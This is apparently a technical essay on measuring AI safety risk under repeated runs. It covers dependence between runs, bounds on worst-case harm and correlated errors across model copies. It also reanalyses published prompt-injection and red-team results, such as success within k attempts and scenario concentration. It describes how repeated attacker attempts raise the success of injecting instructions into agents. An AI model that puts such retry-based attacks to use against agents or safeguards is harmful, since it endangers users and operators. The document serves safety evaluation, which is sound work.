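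A model update introduces little error into the formula if the evaluator has measured both versions. With a harm rate of 0.5% for 50 uses and 1.5% for the next 50, the chance of at least one harmful run is 63.4%, the same to three digits as with a constant 1%. An evaluator who tested only the first version would predict 39.4%. Updates can also come from sources other than the model's developer. Mustahsan and colleagues list changes in server configuration and software versions among the causes of variation between runs of an agent that uses external tools.

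If developers patch a fault after it first causes harm, the patch reduces the expected number of harmful runs but doesn't change the chance of at least one. For a single fault with a 1% chance of harm per use, an immediate patch reduces the expected number of harmful runs in 100 uses from 1 to 0.634. The harm rate after a patch therefore needs its own estimate, because pooling the records from before and after the patch gives a rate that applies to neither version.

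Finally, the prompts in real use may differ from those in the test. Kim and colleagues varied the names and numbers in mathematics problems and found that one value could account for most of a model's failures. In a problem about coloured balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. The test used every value equally often. If real users asked about 2/7 twice as often, the same model's failure rate would be about 80% higher. The forecasts that Schwarzer and Niekum examined similarly failed when real use included a rare kind of prompt missing from the evaluation.

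### Bounds that need no independence

An evaluator who knows only the average chance of harm μ can still bound the chance of at least one harmful run in k:

μ ≤ Pr(at least one harmful run) ≤ min(1, kμ).

The lower bound holds because the chance of at least one failure is no smaller than the chance that any single run fails, and so no smaller than the average of those chances. The upper bound is the sum of the chances for the separate runs, which counts any overlap more than once. *Bounding the Maximum of Dependent Random Variables* (2013) derives its general bound on a maximum from the same step. The runs reach the lower bound when either all of them fail or none do, and the upper bound when no two ever fail together. The fixed list of 100 prompts reaches the upper bound, since kμ = 1 and one failure is certain.

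For μ = 0.01 and k = 100, the chance of at least one harmful run lies between 0.01 and 1. Independence gives about 0.63, which is much closer to the top of this range than to the bottom. Under any dependence, the true chance is at most 1/(1 − 1/e), or about 1.58, times the chance under independence, 1 − (1 − μ)ᵏ. Wrongly assuming independence can therefore overstate the chance by a factor of about 63 in this example, but can understate it by a factor of at most about 1.58.

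That reassurance does not extend to several harmful runs. The chance of at least r harmful runs can be as high as kμ/r, which is 0.1 for ten harmful runs in 100. Assuming independence gives 0.00000008, so the assumption can understate this chance by a factor of more than a million. It is therefore much less of a problem for a team planning its response to one incident than for a team planning for ten at once.

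Lin, Sun and Wang (2026), in *Optimal transport and risk measurement for order statistics*, extend such bounds to outcomes with any distribution. For the highest of k severity scores, perfect dependence gives the lowest values and a pattern in which the runs' worst outcomes never coincide gives the highest. If the runs have the same distribution, this pattern means that exactly one of the k runs falls in its worst 1/k of outcomes, and that run has the highest score. The expected worst score is then the tail average over the worst 1/k of runs. So, for any dependence,

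μ ≤ E[max(X₁, …, Xₖ)] ≤ average severity of the worst 1/k of runs,

where μ is now the mean severity. The convex order ranks the upper bound, since the more spread-out of two models has a tail average at least as high at every level. An evaluator who knows nothing about the dependence can therefore still say which model has the worse possible expected worst score.

Perfect dependence between runs gives the lowest expected maximum harm but the most variable total harm. Côté and Wang recount the classic result that, among all ways of linking the runs' given distributions, perfect dependence makes the sum largest in the convex order. So a provider that fears one catastrophic run and an insurer that pays for all the damage would disagree about which kind of dependence is worse.

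Lin and colleagues apply their bounds to records of flight disruptions at eight US airports that share a reserve. They show that assuming either independence or perfect dependence without justification can leave the reserve too small. This is because the reserve has to cover days when several airports have trouble, so the relevant quantity is one of the middle ranks instead of the maximum.

### Whether the ranking of two models survives

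The convex order ranks the expected worst of k independent runs. To see whether it still does so under dependence, it helps to separate a model's severity distribution from the link between its runs. As before, one can simulate each run by drawing a number U uniformly between 0 and 1 and reading off F⁻¹(U). Now the k numbers may depend on one another. Let δ(u) be the probability that all of them are at or below u. Then

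E[max(X₁, …, Xₖ)] = ∫₀¹ F⁻¹(u) dδ(u).

The joint distribution of the uniform numbers is called a copula, and δ is its diagonal. Cattaneo, Masini and Underwood (2025), in *Sharp Anti-Concentration Inequalities for Extremum Statistics via Copulas*, use the fact that the maximum depends on the copula only through δ. They also cite the exact conditions for a function δ to be a diagonal: δ(1) = 1, δ(u) is never above u, and δ never decreases or has a slope greater than k. For independent runs, δ(u) = uᵏ, and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

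The ranking still holds if two models share the same convex δ. The slope of a convex δ rises with u, so the expected maximum is again an average that a mean-preserving spread cannot lower. *Remarks on equality of two distributions under some partial orders* (2015) reaches the same conclusion by writing such averages as mixtures of tail averages.

Cattaneo and colleagues show that the diagonal δ is convex for many standard kinds of dependence, including independence, perfect dependence and every copula that comes from a joint normal distribution. It is also convex for the Clayton, Frank and Gumbel families, which are common in finance and insurance, and for mixtures of copulas with convex diagonals. The severity example with 50 runs shows how the gap changes. Model A scores 0.25 with probability 0.08, model B scores 1 with probability 0.02, and both otherwise score 0.

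| Dependence, the same for both models | Expected worst of 50, A | Expected worst of 50, B |
|---|---|---|
| All runs have the same outcome | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Same outcome half the time, otherwise independent | 0.133 | 0.328 |
| Independent runs | 0.246 | 0.636 |
| Worst outcomes never coincide | 0.250 | 1.000 |

When the runs are perfectly dependent, the expected worst score over 50 runs equals the expected score of a single run. The models have the same mean, so they tie in this case. B has the higher expected worst score in every other row.

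But a shared cause does not guarantee a convex δ. For example, agents built on two models, S and T, might summarise documents, half of them mild and half severe. Model S scores 0 or 0.5 on mild documents and 0.5 or 1 on severe ones. Model T scores 0 or 0.25 on mild documents and 0.75 or 1 on severe ones. Within each kind of document, the two scores are equally likely and the runs are independent. Both models have a mean severity of 0.5, and T's scores are a mean-preserving spread of S's. Over ten runs on ten separate documents, T has the higher expected worst score, 0.985 against 0.972. If all ten runs use the same document, S has the higher expected worst score, 0.750 against 0.625.

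The ranking reverses because ten runs on a document are almost certain to include the model's worst score on it. On a severe document, the worst score is 1 for both models, so T's extra spread makes no difference. On a mild document, it is 0.5 for S and only 0.25 for T. The two models have the same dependence structure, but its δ is not convex, because it is steep just below u = 0.5 and flat just above it. When many runs share a document, the overall severity distributions are therefore not enough to rank the models, and an evaluator has to compare their worst scores document by document.

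If the two models are ranked by a stronger order, their ranking can carry over to the worst of k runs under some further kinds of dependence. *Preservation of some stochastic orders by distortion functions* (Arriaza and Sordo, 2024) studies the excess wealth order, which compares the expected excess over each percentile of a model's own distribution. For continuous distributions, the paper shows that this order carries over to the maximum under a condition weaker than convexity of δ. Roughly, the chance that at least one of the k runs falls in the worst share p of the model's outcomes must grow less than proportionally with p. If the lowest possible score is 0 for both models, their expected worst scores are then in the same order. S and T do not satisfy the excess wealth order, because T has the smaller expected excess over its 60th percentile.

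If the two models have different kinds of dependence, their severity distributions alone don't determine which has the higher expected worst score. Over 50 runs, B's expected worst score is 0.02 if all its runs have the same outcome, while A's is 0.246 if its runs are independent. The ranking can also reverse under partial dependence. If B's runs all have the same outcome with some probability and are otherwise independent, A has the higher expected worst score once that probability exceeds about 63%.

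Models also normally differ in dependence when runs share a prompt, because a model whose failure probability P varies more between prompts has a higher ρ. Two models with the same harm rate have identical distributions for a single yes-or-no outcome, so any difference in their retry risk must come from the dependence. This is why more spread in P lowers retry risk, even though more spread in severity raises the expected worst severity across independent runs.

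Forecasts for large k also require information about dependence. The Gumbel projection of worst-prompt risk is based on the classical theorem on the limits of maxima, which *Limiting Behavior of Maxima under Dependence* (2024) extends to dependent variables. With dependence, the limit is affected by how δ changes as k grows. A line fitted to the highest scores of independent test prompts does not capture this effect.

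### Whether copies of one model fail together

Two copies of a model draw their random choices separately, so one might expect their errors to be independent. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested this with 2.51 million answers to 529 estimation questions. They placed copies of a model in teams of 2 to 30 and recorded each copy's answer before the copies communicated. After they subtracted the average error for the question and the run, the errors of two teammates had a correlation between −0.010 and 0.032, depending on the model, so the copies were practically independent given the question.

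Over all questions, however, the median model had a ρ of 0.906, because its copies tended to make the same error on the same question. Thirty copies were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. Averaging the answers of a team of 30 reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, whereas it would have reduced the error by 74–79% if the answers had no shared error on each question. Three rounds of debate made the answers within a team much more alike but left the shared error unchanged. For harm, the corresponding case would be a committee of copies that agrees on an unsafe action.

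Teammates' errors in Fortuna and Bertalanič's data also had a shared cause that was easy to miss, the version of the prompt. Some models had used different versions in different runs, and all members of a team had the same version. When Fortuna and Bertalanič subtracted only the average error for the question, teammates' errors had a correlation of up to 0.65.

Programs written by language models also tend to fail the same tests. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models solve 224 programming problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. For each pair of programs, they compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected by chance. If two programs each fail four of ten tests, chance would give an average overlap of 1.6 tests. The overlap was significantly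 larger than expected for 65.9% of pairs on ordinary inputs and for 71.8% on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size.

The comparison treats all tests as equally hard, so some of the excess comes from tests that are difficult for every program. This makes no difference to a developer who relies on backup copies, because a difficult input is a shared cause that can make the copies fail together. When five programs voted on each result, they achieved 44% of the reliability gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five came from the same model, they achieved 24%. Changing the style of the prompt hardly helped.

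Errors on the mathematics problems of Kim and colleagues may explain why voting helps so little. On one problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B made 86% of its errors when the recipe used 1 cup of water, repeatedly introducing an unnecessary unit conversion. On another, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite made 81% of its errors when an area was 35, where it miscalculated 35 × 43. These errors remained after a majority vote over 16 answers. Votes over more answers removed the occasional slips and left a higher concentration of repeated errors.

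Using different models reduces the correlation but does not remove it. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's data, single answers from two different models had a correlation of 0.591, so 30 such answers were equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are more strongly correlated between accurate models and between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. If that pattern holds, backup systems made from the most accurate models will share more of their errors.

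Pairwise correlations can also understate how often every system fails, which is the rarest and worst event. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measures how often 67 models all answer a question incorrectly. For open-ended mathematics, code and science questions, a calculation from pairwise correlations understated this rate by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. When the same science questions were multiple-choice, the models almost never all answered incorrectly. Since harmful responses are usually open-ended, the open-ended result is probably more relevant, although neither test measured harm.

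### Checking for dependence

These studies give evaluators good reason to measure dependence before using any formula that assumes independent runs. This requires several runs for each suspected cause. To study system prompts, for example, a tester would combine each one with many user requests and run every combination more than once. Mustahsan and colleagues found that estimates of ρ settled after 8 to 16 runs per question for structured tasks and needed at least 32 for complex reasoning. With a harm rate of 1%, the number of prompts may matter more than the number of runs per prompt, since ten runs on each of 100 prompts would produce only about ten harmful runs.

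A simple way to estimate ρ uses pairs of runs. If q is the estimated chance that two runs with the same cause are both harmful, then

ρ ≈ (q − μ²) / [μ(1 − μ)].

With μ = 0.01 and q = 0.00109, this gives ρ = 0.1. The value of q is the unbiased estimate of recurrence risk for two runs. Mustahsan and colleagues' published formula instead uses the variance of the per-question averages, which includes some of the random variation between runs. With eight runs per question, it would give a ρ of about 0.11 even if the runs were uncorrelated. With 64 runs the error is about 0.015, so it matters mainly for the one agent that they ran eight times.

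The tester should then look for causes at other levels. Grouping the same results by request, system prompt, document, server and date gives a separate ρ for each, and a high ρ shows where independence fails. Each request also needs several wordings, with repeated runs of each, because runs with a single wording cannot show how much the wording matters. If one model is meant to catch another's mistakes, the tester should compare the two directly. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) does this with five runs of each model per question. It pairs runs of one model with runs of the other and, among the pairs with at least one wrong answer, counts how often both give the same wrong answer.

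A developer can detect change by running a fixed set of prompts at regular intervals and comparing the results prompt by prompt. The average alone can miss a change, because an update can fix the model's responses to some prompts and break its responses to an equal number of others, which leaves both μ and the spread of P the same. For attackers, the developer can compare success rates by attempt number among requests that have not yet produced harm.

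If these checks reveal a shared cause, the evaluator can estimate the risk by simulation. Each simulated deployment draws one cause from the test data, then draws runs only from that cause, and records the worst score and the number of harmful runs. Without a further assumption about P, the simulation can use no more runs per cause than the evaluation made. If the checks instead reveal change over time, old results cannot establish the future harm rate, and the evaluator needs to test the new version or the new kind of attack separately.

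## What repeated testing of real models has found

Testing the convex order on real models would require two models with the same average harm, many runs of both on the same prompts, and the results for each prompt. Published studies supply parts of this. Some sampled each prompt thousands of times but did not match the models' averages. Others happen to include models with nearly equal averages but give only one or two summary figures for each model.

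### Ten thousand runs of each request

Angell and colleagues ran 313 harmful requests, none of which used a jailbreak, 10,000 times each on five models. They also collected one response per request with greedy decoding, which removes randomness by always picking the most likely next word. The table shows the share of requests that produced a harmful response.

| Model | In a single greedy run | At least once in 10,000 random runs |
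|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie in the greedy test, with five harmful answers each, but differ by ten percentage points after 10,000 runs. A greedy run does not measure average harm, so these results do not establish that the two models have equal average harm but unequal worst cases. For example, a model that refuses a request in 70% of random runs and answers it harmfully in the other 30% will probably refuse it in the greedy run. Angell and colleagues do not list the models' average harm rates among their main results.

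The right-hand column is the retry risk for k = 10,000. Qwen gave harmful answers to more requests than Llama up to about 1,000 runs per request, and to fewer after that. If their harm rates were equal, this crossing would rule out a convex order between their failure probabilities, because the more spread-out model would have the lower retry risk for every k from 2 upwards. A more likely explanation is that Qwen has both a higher harm rate and a wider spread, failing fairly often on some requests and almost never on others. Qwen gave no harmful response to about 36% of requests in 10,000 runs, compared with 26% for Llama.

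### Measuring very small probabilities

Ten thousand runs per request take a lot of compute and still give only a rough estimate of how often a rare failure occurs. Ten harmful responses in 10,000 runs are compatible with a true probability between about 0.0005 and 0.0018. Angell and colleagues therefore used importance sampling, which draws from a distribution where the rare event is common and then corrects for the change. They altered a copy of the model to give harmful responses more often, and sampled from the copy. They then weighted each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. The sum of these weights divided by the total number of samples is an unbiased estimate of the original model's failure probability.

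Suppose the original model responds harmfully with probability 0.0001 and the copy with probability 0.1, and every harmful response is 1,000 times as likely under the copy. About 50 of 500 samples from the copy will be harmful, each with a weight of 0.001, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500 = 0.0001. By contrast, 500 samples from the original model have only about a 5% chance of including any harmful response. In practice the weights vary, and a few responses can dominate the estimate if the copy differs too much from the original. Angell and colleagues searched for a copy that kept the estimation error small. With 10 to 20 times fewer samples, they matched the estimates from 10,000 direct runs. The method requires access to the model's parameters, so outside testers cannot use it on closed models.

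Estimates like these could supply the failure probabilities for an excess curve, including values far below one in 10,000. Like observed failure rates, though, they exaggerate the spread of those probabilities, and the exaggeration is greater for a model whose altered copy gives noisier estimates. An evaluator can correct the variance by making two independent estimates for each request and multiplying them, because the product is an unbiased estimate of P².

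Angell and colleagues also used importance sampling to measure the effect of the harmless rewordings described earlier. In its original wording, the question about spreading xenophobic attitudes had an estimated failure probability of about one in a million for Phi-4 and one in eight million for Llama-3.1-8B. With the worst of 25 rewordings, these estimates rose to 0.19 and 0.28. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the change somewhat, but when the worst rewordings were sampled directly, it did take fewer runs to get harmful responses.

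The measured spread of P depends on what counts as one prompt. P varies more if the evaluator treats each wording as a separate prompt than if the evaluator averages over wordings and records one probability per request. By Jensen's inequality, the averaged probabilities are below the separate ones in the convex order. Two models can be compared only if the evaluator treats wordings the same way for both.

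### Shallow and deep tests of the same prompts

Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing (APST) borrows an idea from reliability engineering, where testers expose electronics to heat or vibration to make faults appear sooner. APST stresses a language model by sampling its responses repeatedly, sometimes at a higher temperature setting. Two 2026 papers describe the method: *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* and Broadwater's *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*. Both test GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B on prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark based on regulations and company policies.

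The shallow stage uses three runs per prompt at temperature 0. A safe response scores 1, a response that neither clearly refuses nor fully complies scores 0.5, and a harmful or incoherent one scores 0. The deep stage uses 100 runs per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* reports shallow scores of 0.989 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.978 for Gemma on its 90 prompts. With 100 runs per prompt, 7.8% of GPT-OSS's responses and 19.5% of Gemma's counted as failures. According to the paper, shallow testing had hidden this 2.5-fold difference.

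More runs cannot explain the drop in average scores, because an average over three runs has the same expected value as an average over 100 on the same prompts and settings. The paper reports that in the deep stage, 92.2% of GPT-OSS's responses were safe and 0.5% earned half credit, which gives an average score of about 0.924. The same calculation gives 0.876 for Gemma. These averages are about four and six standard errors below the shallow scores, respectively, even if all 270 shallow runs of each model were independent. Something else must have differed between the two stages, perhaps the way the responses were scored.

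Most of GPT-OSS's failures were incoherent text, while most of Gemma's were responses that did not clearly refuse. If only harmful responses count, the failure rate is 1.3% for GPT-OSS and 5.4% for Gemma. Gemma has the higher average under each of the paper's definitions of failure, so these models are not an example of equal averages with different worst cases.

Broadwater finds that models with similar benchmark scores differed by up to a factor of two in failure probability under deeper sampling. But differences had already appeared with three runs per prompt, where three of the models failed in about 7–11% of runs and the fourth in 31.9%. The benchmark score makes such gaps look smaller because it gives half credit to responses that count as full failures under deeper sampling.

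Broadwater also describes failure probability as rising with the number of runs before it levels off, which is true only of the chance of at least one failure. Gemma showed the same pattern as Qwen in the larger study by Broadwater and Broadwater. Its failure rate was 0.63% with both five and 150 runs per prompt, while the number of prompts with at least one failure rose from 84 to 290 out of 5,694. If every prompt had a 0.63% chance of failure per run, about 3,500 would have failed at least once in 150 runs, so Gemma's failures were highly concentrated in a small share of prompts.

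Part of this concentration may come from the low temperature of 0.2. A fully deterministic model either always or never fails on a given prompt, so P is always 0 or 1, which is the most spread-out distribution that its mean allows.

The variation between prompts is also partly predictable. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a classifier on the five-run results and used it to rank the prompts that had looked equally safe because Qwen had not failed on them in five runs. In the 150-run test, Qwen failed at least once on 40.8% of the prompts in the riskiest tenth of the ranking, compared with 16.0% of all the ranked prompts.

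### Success rates by number of attempts

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, sometimes give an attacker's chance of success for several numbers of attempts. We can compare these figures with what i.i.d. attempts would give. The oldest figures here come from a 2025 prompt-injection test of Claude Opus 4.5 by the security firm Gray Swan, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The others come from Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026).

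| Model | One attempt | Attempts, k | Reported success within k | If attempts were i.i.d. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 37.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 (September) | 0.6% | 15 | 6.5% | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 (September) | 0.4% | 15 | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September) | 0.1% | 15 | 1.0% | 1.5% |

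The shortfall noted earlier for GPT-5.6 Sol appears in every row. A simple mixture, in which each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of cases and no chance in the rest, reproduces the results for Opus 4.5 almost exactly. It gives the attacker a success rate of 4.7% with one attempt, 34% within ten and 63% within 100. Other distributions would fit these three figures equally well. But if attempts within a case are independent, at least a third of cases must have a success probability below 3% per attempt. Otherwise, the attacker would have succeeded in more than 63% of cases within 100 attempts.

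For GPT-5.6 Sol, a mixture in which 22% of cases have a 14% chance of success per attempt and the rest have none would give the reported success rates of 3.1% for one attempt and 20.0% within 15. The Fable 5.1 rates are too small to show whether the chance varies between cases. A rate that rounds to 0.1% per attempt could be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.15%, so i.i.d. attempts could give a success rate of between 0.7% and 2.2% within 15. The whole test produced only five successes in about 7,100 runs.

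This reasoning depends on what an attempt is. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) describes Gray Swan's older benchmark, which has results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Thousands of people refined attacks against a set of models, and Gray Swan selected attacks that had worked on several of those models. The newer benchmark also uses attacks from competitions. The July version had 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios and the September version had 1,804 across 37, so their results are not comparable. Opus 5's rate within 15 attempts was 2.0% on the July version and 4.8% on the September version.

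The cards do not explain how the k attacks in a series are chosen. If each attempt paired a random attack with a random scenario, the attempts would be i.i.d. and there would be no shortfall. The attempts in a series must therefore share something, most likely the scenario. Choosing attacks without repeats cannot explain the shortfall, because it raises the chance of at least one success.

The reported single-attempt rate can also differ from the share of runs in which an attack succeeded. In the September test, an older model answered whenever a safety classifier blocked a request to the newer one. For Fable 5, attacks succeeded in 1.13% of the runs that an older model answered and 1.43% of those that Fable 5 answered itself. The share across all runs must lie between these two values, but the reported single-attempt rate is 0.6%. Equal weighting of scenarios, regardless of how many attacks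 each has, could explain the difference, but the card does not state the weights.

Tests with many attempts per scenario can show spread even more clearly. Citing the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reported that a single attack on an agent using a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time, and that the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one success in 200 would be practically certain. The 78.6% figure matches 11 out of 14, and Anthropic's later tests of this kind have 14 scenarios, so all 200 attempts probably failed in three scenarios.

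### Pairs with nearly equal averages

The closest match in averages comes from a week-long contest described in Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5. Human attackers tried to inject instructions into several models without knowing which was which. They succeeded with 0.19% of attacks against both Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but on different kinds of task:

| Task | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
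| Coding | 0.10% | 0.41% |
| Tool use | 0.35% | 0% |
| Computer use | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| All attacks | 0.19% | 0.19% |

Opus 4.8 has both the higher maximum and the lower minimum, as a more spread-out model would. But its worst category is only slightly worse than Sonnet 5's, and three categories are too few to establish an order. The contest also let each person submit at most one successful attack per scenario and model, so easy scenarios contributed fewer successes than they would have in repeated sampling.

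The September card has further pairs from tests with the same number of attempts at every scenario. In the coding test, the attacker had trained on the same 40 scenarios against earlier models, and extra safeguards called probes checked for injected instructions. The other two tests ran without probes. The last column is the number of scenarios expected to have at least one success if all were equally vulnerable.

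| Test | Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Expected if equally vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 4 | 13.9 |
| | Fable 5 | 2.50% | 6 | 13.9 |
| Browser use, 110 scenarios, 10 attempts each | Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 | 20.9 |
| | Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 | 25.8 |
| Coding, 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Sonnet 5, with thinking | 15.76% | 35 | 40.0 |
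| | Opus 5, without thinking | 17.00% | 40 | 40.0 |

In five of the six rows, successful attacks were concentrated in fewer scenarios than expected. Differences between the paired models are harder to interpret, because in each pair the model with the lower average also had fewer scenarios with a success. The coding pair gives the strongest hint of a difference in how success rates vary between scenarios. Attacks succeeded almost as often against Sonnet 5 as against Opus 5, but Sonnet 5 withstood all 200 attempts in five scenarios, while Opus 5 failed at least once in every scenario. Sonnet 5's rates may therefore vary more, which would give it the lower retry risk. But five scenarios are weak evidence, and an older model gave some of the answers counted as Opus 5's.

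Such substitutions can make a comparison between two models meaningless. In another coding test, attacks succeeded 9.26% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.70% against Fable 5, with successes in 31 of 40 scenarios for each. The results are similar because Claude Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 and 99% of those sent to Fable 5.

The September card also corrects the computer-use comparison of Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5 described earlier. Gray Swan found that the Opus 5 runs labelled "without thinking" had used thinking. With thinking switched off, attacks succeeded 3.29% of the time and in five scenarios, rather than the 0.43% and one scenario originally reported. The original figures still describe two models with nearly equal averages, but both had thinking switched on.

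Averages from one test cannot be combined with repeated-attempt results from another. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's average success rates for injected instructions as 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Anthropic's July test ranked the three models in the opposite order, with success rates within 15 attempts of 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. The two companies used different attacks and scenarios, so the models' single-attempt rates may have been quite different in Anthropic's test. The figures therefore don't establish that models with similar averages have very different retry risks.

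### What a published table would need

None of these studies tests whether two models' harm distributions are in convex order. The toxicity comparison by Nitsure and colleagues comes closer because it used a dominance test, but it did not match the models on average toxicity.

A reader cannot run the test with only the two figures in Anthropic's tables, the share of successful attempts and the share of scenarios with at least one success. For example, the July card reports a coding result for Opus 5 of 0.41% of attempts and 8 of 40 scenarios, or about 33 successes in 8,000 attempts. One scenario might account for 26 of those successes and seven others for one each, or all eight might have four or five. The highest success rate in any scenario would be 13% in the first case and 2.5% in the second. The estimated chance of at least one success in ten attempts on a random scenario would be 2.8%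 in the first case and 3.8% in the second. The estimated chance that two attempts on a random scenario both succeed would be about six times as high in the first case as in the second.

To check the order, a reader would need:

- the number of runs and the number of harmful runs for each prompt and model, or the number of runs at each severity grade if severity is the quantity of interest;
- prompt labels that match across models and show which prompts are rewordings of the same request;
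- the sampling settings, the safeguards in use, and which model produced each answer;
- the judge's error rates, measured separately for each model;
- for attacks, whether an attempt repeats the same text, uses a new text or builds on earlier attempts, and whether testing stops after a success.

If every prompt had the same number of runs, a reader could compare the averages, estimate retry and recurrence risk up to that number of runs, and check whether the counts are ordered. Matching labels would also let the reader resample whole prompts, as Milletarì and Kundu's earlier work on standard errors requires.

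For the coding test, the main addition would be 40 whole numbers per model. Developers could publish them and identify each scenario by a code number, without releasing the text of any attack.
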